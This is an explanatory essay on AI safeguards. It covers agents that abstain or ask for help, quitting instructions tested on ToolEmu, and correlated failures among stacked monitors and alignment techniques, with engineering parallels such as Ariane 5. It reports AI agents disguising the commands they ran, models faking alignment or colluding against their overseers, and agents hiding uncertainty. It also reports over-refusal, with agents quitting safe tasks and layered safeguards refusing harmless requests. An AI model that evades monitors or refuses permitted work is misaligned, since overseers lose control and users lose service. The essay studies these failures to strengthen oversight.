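A mentor may be unavailable or too slow to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent can follow the policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The agent knows how far each situation is from a completely familiar one, where the policy does well, and it knows a limit L on how fast the reward can change with distance.

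Liaw and Plaut first show that some caution is necessary. If situations very far from familiar ones are common enough, an agent that follows its policy at the first step, regardless of what it sees, can have an infinite expected loss. But caution cannot always succeed. If every situation is far from familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there. It could miss a reward at every step if it always abstains, and the result could be disastrous if it tries the policy even once.

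Their algorithm draws a circle around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and divides the inside into small squares. Outside the circle, the agent always abstains. In each square, the agent follows its policy until the average result is bad enough to show that the policy does harm there, and then abstains in that square permanently. For a million steps, the radius is about 14. If L is 1, no mistake inside the circle can lose much more than 14 points, which is bad but tolerable over a million steps.

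If situations keep coming from one fixed distribution, the agent's average reward per step approaches what it would earn by always making the right choice. The agent gives up reward for the sake of caution when it abstains outside the circle.

A regime change would break this assumption. Suppose the agent has followed its policy 10,000 times in one square, with an average reward of 0.5, and the world then changes so that each further attempt gives a reward of -1. The average stays positive for the next 5,000 attempts, so the agent keeps going. The algorithm only guards against unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't protect the agent when a familiar one becomes dangerous.

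Liaw and Plaut also point out that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable. A loss of any size becomes tolerable if T is large enough, which is not true of a fatal accident.

### Classifiers that may abstain on anything

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) makes no assumption about where new inputs come from, so an attacker who knows the algorithm may choose all of them. The classifier learns from labelled examples, then uses a batch of new, unlabelled inputs to determine which of them to classify and which to refuse.

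The classifier abstains when two explanations of the training data give different answers for an input. Suppose every dose of a drug up to 20 milligrams in the training data was safe and every dose of 40 milligrams or more was harmful. Safety limits of 25 and 35 milligrams both fit the data, but a dose of 30 is harmful under the first and safe under the second, so the classifier abstains. It can still classify a dose of 50 as harmful, because every limit that fits the data gives that answer. The same idea applies to CoinRun, where "fetch the coin" and "run right" both fit the training levels but lead to different actions when the coin is moved. The method detects this kind of ambiguity directly, without a measure of distance.

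The classifier is guaranteed to answer at most a share ε of the new inputs wrongly and to refuse at most a share ε of inputs from the original source. With n training examples, an equally large batch of new inputs and a class of rules with VC dimension d, ε is roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is about 1%.

The number of refusals on shifted inputs has no such limit. It can rise with the total variation distance between old and new inputs:

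share refused ≤ ε + TV(old, new)

If every new dose is between 20 and 40 milligrams, the classifier may refuse them all. At the company with a million conversations a day, an ε of 1% would allow up to 10,000 refusals a day in normal times, which its reviewers could handle. If a tenth of the traffic came from a new regime, there could be about 110,000 refusals a day, nine times what the reviewers can read.

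As with conformal prediction, a limit on the overall error rate gives little protection against rare harms. The guarantee also requires the correct rule to belong to the known class and stay the same. If regulators lowered the safe dose to 15 milligrams, the classifier would confidently approve a dose of 18.

### Language-model agents that may quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few added instructions can make language-model agents more cautious. They gave 12 models 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The users' requests are well-meant but leave out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

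Each model did every task under each of three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second explicitly allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, unless it could first gather that information safely. A language model then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

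The detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, an agent told only about the option noticed that the note was ambiguous but still sent the money to the first address. The agent with detailed instructions stopped and asked which address to use.

The effect of the detailed instructions varied widely between models.

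| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points of safety on average and lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only about 0.15 points of safety, and their helpfulness rose slightly. The overall average loss of 0.03 points therefore understates the loss in helpfulness for the models whose safety improved most.

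An agent that quits before it does anything risky automatically gets the top safety score, so the small drop in helpfulness is the more informative result. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But ToolEmu consists of tasks designed to go wrong. Suppose an agent in ordinary use gets 1,000 tasks, 10 of them risky, and quits 7 of the risky ones and 10% of the rest. It would abandon 99 safe tasks to avoid 7 risky ones, and users might soon remove the instruction to quit.

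Plaut notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of reminding a model to be careful, and plans to test a safety reminder that doesn't mention quitting. Even so, the instruction about quitting takes almost no effort to add, so it could be worthwhile for agents that handle money or medical records.

### Scarce helpers, harmful stops and agents that do not ask

Asking for help may become impractical if each supervisor has too many agents. Plaut replies that high-stakes work should use only agents that people can at least partially supervise, but expects commercial pressure to override this advice in some cases. The programme therefore also studies agents that have to act without help.

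The reply deals with the average number of requests better than with their timing. The theorems bound how many questions one agent asks over a whole run, and assume that the mentor answers each one immediately. In the San Francisco blackout, many Waymo cars asked for help at once, and the company's staff fell behind.

Waiting for an answer can also do harm, as it did when a stalled car delayed an ambulance that day. A surgical robot cannot simply stop in the middle of an operation. Plaut responds that an agent can abstain without stopping, by following any fallback policy known to be safe, even if it achieves little. When some risk is unavoidable, Plaut would have the agent leave the decision to a supervisor, who may choose to take the risk.

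This puts much of the burden on whoever designs the fallback. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining earns exactly 0 in every situation. If stopping could also be disastrous, an agent with nobody to ask would again have to choose between two options without knowing which was safer. A fallback can also become unsafe when conditions change. Pulling over is usually safe for a driverless car, but not if the roadside is flooded. Developers therefore need to test the fallback under changed conditions as carefully as they test the normal behaviour.

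Finally, a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that this is likely, but says the approach is meant to be part of training an aligned agent, not a way to catch a misaligned one after release. Designers would make the agent uncertain about its own objective, which gives it a reason to ask what people want.

That reply is fair if the training works, but the CoinRun agent shows that an agent can fail to ask for help without hiding anything. It had learned the wrong goal, and its internal state apparently contained nothing about the coin that could have made it uncertain about that goal. Developers would still need a separate monitor for agents that are confidently wrong as well as agents that deceive.

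## Several safeguards at once, and failures that coincide

Adding a separate monitor to an agent that can ask for help is an example of defence in depth, which means using several safeguards, each meant to catch what the others miss. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use arithmetic to show why combining several safeguards is appealing. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a risk of 1%. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

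### When one change weakens every layer

Suppose a harmful conversation has to get past three monitors. In ordinary times each monitor misses 10% of harmful conversations, independently of the others. In a new regime, which holds 5% of the time, each misses 90%. The average miss rate of each monitor is

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

A developer who assumes independence would multiply the three averages and expect a joint miss rate of 0.14³, or 0.27%. But all three monitors enter the new regime at the same moment, so the correct calculation multiplies within each regime and then takes the average:

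0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.9³ ≈ 3.7%

The true rate is about 14 times the estimate, and 97% of it comes from the new regime. Adding more layers of the same kind lowers the estimate much faster than it improves protection.

| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | True joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.0000003% | 1.7% |

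At the company with 10 harmful conversations a day, all three monitors would miss the same conversation once every 100 days in ordinary times and about seven times a day in the new regime. Tests in ordinary times would not reveal this, since all three would miss only about one in 1,000 harmful test conversations.

Replacing the third monitor with one that misses 30% of harmful conversations in both regimes lowers the joint miss rate from 3.7% to 1.5%, even though the new monitor is worse on average.

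*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a control system for generative AI, argues that without measured diversity among the layers, a developer may not be able to defend a joint failure rate lower than that of the strongest single layer. In the original example, that rate is 14%, compared with the 0.27% obtained by multiplying the layers' failure rates.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers faced this problem in redundant equipment long before AI. When one event disables several components, they call it a common-cause failure. A component's beta factor is the share of its failures that come from such events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance.

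Even a small beta factor can dominate the risk. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause from the rest. For two barriers,

chance that both fail = q(shared) + (1 − q(shared)) × q(1) × q(2)

where q(1) and q(2) are the chances that each barrier fails for its own reasons. Suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time and the beta factor is 5%. The shared cause then contributes 0.05% and the independent failures about 0.01%. A third identical barrier would remove nearly all of the 0.01% and none of the 0.05%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same model to AI systems that audit each other, and finds that extra reviewers of the same kind likewise reduce only the independent part.

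A common-cause failure destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, a main one and a backup with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that both stopped at almost the same time, about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The rocket then veered off course, broke up and exploded.

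The software came from Ariane 4. Engineers had left one number conversion unprotected because they thought the number would stay within its limits, but on Ariane 5's different trajectory it did not. The unit detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over, but here the backup was running the same software on the same flight, so it failed too. Ariane 5 did not need the calculation after lift-off. Nobody had tested the units on the new trajectory, and the Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

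### Alignment techniques that share weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask the same question about techniques for training or designing AI systems to be safe. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might make a technique fail, then used published research and their own reasoning to judge which conditions threaten which techniques. The conditions are:

- High cost: developers refuse to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
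- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable or improve suddenly.
- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend to share people's aims.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other work together against people.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
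- Bad generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
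| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The techniques in the top three rows are the easiest to add to current training methods. With human or AI feedback, people or another AI system rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the highly rated ones. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. The three techniques share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer who used all of them would be protected against few more failures than one who used a single technique.

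Debate and representation engineering have nearly opposite weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai consider them a promising pair, but know of no one who has demonstrated debate in training a highly capable general model. Both techniques can also generalise badly, a weakness that threatens every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. A regime change would expose this weakness by putting models in unfamiliar situations.

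All of this rests on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some of their judgements are unsettled. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined work. Dung and Mai mark this technique in the table as free of early deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. A "yes" in the table also doesn't indicate how likely a failure is, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it. The similarity of the top three techniques is the most convincing finding, because it follows from their shared training process.

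### What makes failures less alike

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. It used 560 actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns from Yang's own software, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
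|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. But it also found that more accurate models share more errors, so adding a model from a second developer may help less as models improve.

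Combining different mechanisms worked better, but the text patterns also work well only under certain conditions. They missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems, which they were not written to cover. On a set of risky scripts from another research team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the patterns' failures overlapped much more with the judges'. Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the failures are independent, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests. A real attacker could look for an action that gets past both the patterns and the judges.

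Different sources of information can matter more than different reviewers. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) studied groups of three AI reviewers that decide by a two-thirds vote. The groups failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks in normal conditions and on 99.6% when the reviewers shared a faulty observation. At the Large Hadron Collider, engineers can detect a cooling failure from flow, pressure or temperature, so one bad sensor would not necessarily hide it. An AI developer could similarly compare an agent's transcript with network logs that the agent cannot edit. This comparison would have been useful in OpenAI's test, where some agents disguised the commands they ran.

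Safeguards can also rest on different assumptions. Feng and colleagues, for example, paired a guard model with an anomaly detector and saw a modest gain. A limit on possible harm differs most from a monitor because it doesn't need to detect anything. A cap that halves the damage each missed case can do will still halve it after conditions change, as long as the cap's own assumptions hold. Safeguards also have to be switched on, and OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face incident without several of its usual ones.

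### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks for danger, and a simple, verified backup controller takes over when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the complex controller was a student pilot. The pilot passed out in an F-16, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

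In the version called the Simplex architecture, the monitor applies one rule at each step:

- Predict the state that the complex controller's command would lead to.
- If that state is safe, let the command through unchanged.
- If it is not, use the backup controller's command instead.

A state counts as safe only if the backup can still prevent an accident from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop. For a car that brakes at a rate a, at a distance d from the wall, the highest safe speed is

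v = √(2 × a × d)

With brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the limit at 50 metres is about 102 km/h.

This guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does, so engineers don't need to verify the safeguard again when they change it. They do need to recheck activation probes after updating a model, because the update can invalidate the probes' thresholds.

However, the guarantee depends on the physical model. Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake only a quarter as hard. The monitor still allows 102 km/h at 50 metres, so the backup brakes as designed and the car hits the wall at 88 km/h. Engineers could always assume ice, but the limit at 50 metres would drop to 51 km/h and the backup would keep interrupting on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues,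 2026) instead describes a method that calculates the safe region for current conditions while a robot is running, and switches between several backup controllers. A car using this method would have to recognise that the road was icy.

The rule also protects only against the harms that engineers include when they define "safe". *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such work on driving has focused on matters like avoiding collisions and staying on the road, not on whether the vehicle can still complete its task. A Waymo car waiting at a dark traffic signal could pass the collision check while blocking an ambulance.

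Software agents have no equations of motion, so a developer cannot calculate their "stopping distance". The closest equivalent may be whether the operator can undo an action. If the backup plan is to restore a database from a saved copy, the monitor should let the agent edit the database but block any command that would delete the copy.

### What extra layers cost

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore made it act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

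False alarms from several monitors can cancel out the gain in recall. Suppose the company's three monitors each flag 1% of harmless conversations, independently, and staff review anything that any of them flags. In ordinary times the monitors flag virtually all 10 harmful conversations, but they also produce about 29,700 false alarms a day. The reviewers can read 12,000 alerts, so they find about 4 harmful conversations, compared with 9 if there were only one monitor.

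Requiring two monitors to agree would cut false alarms to about 300 a day and still catch 97% of harmful conversations. In the new regime, though, this rule would catch only 3%, compared with 27% if one alarm were enough. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds that the rule for combining votes is a single point of failure, which adding voters cannot fix.

Layers can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, applied seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, an older small model, and gave it 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the requests between them. Together they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, which may explain the extra refusals.

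Then there is misplaced confidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the usual formula, their verdicts carry as much information as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. When two monitors agree that a conversation is harmless, nobody looks at it again, so a shared mistake looks the same as a correct answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gets round this by giving models both a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them.

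A better score for one layer can be misleading too. Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns and cut the patterns' miss rate by a fifth. But when combined with any three of the judges, the improved patterns caught no more harmful actions than the original ones had, because the judges were already catching the actions that the new rules caught.

Sending cases to human review can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers catch all of these and 9.8% if nobody reads them. With an overloaded review team, the real rate would fall somewhere in between.

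Yang recommends measuring the whole stack of safeguards together, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. Examples from ordinary traffic would give the three monitors in the first example a joint miss rate of 0.1%. To find the other 3.6 percentage points, the developer would have to test the monitors on cases from the new regime, as Ariane's engineers needed to test their units on the new rocket's trajectory.
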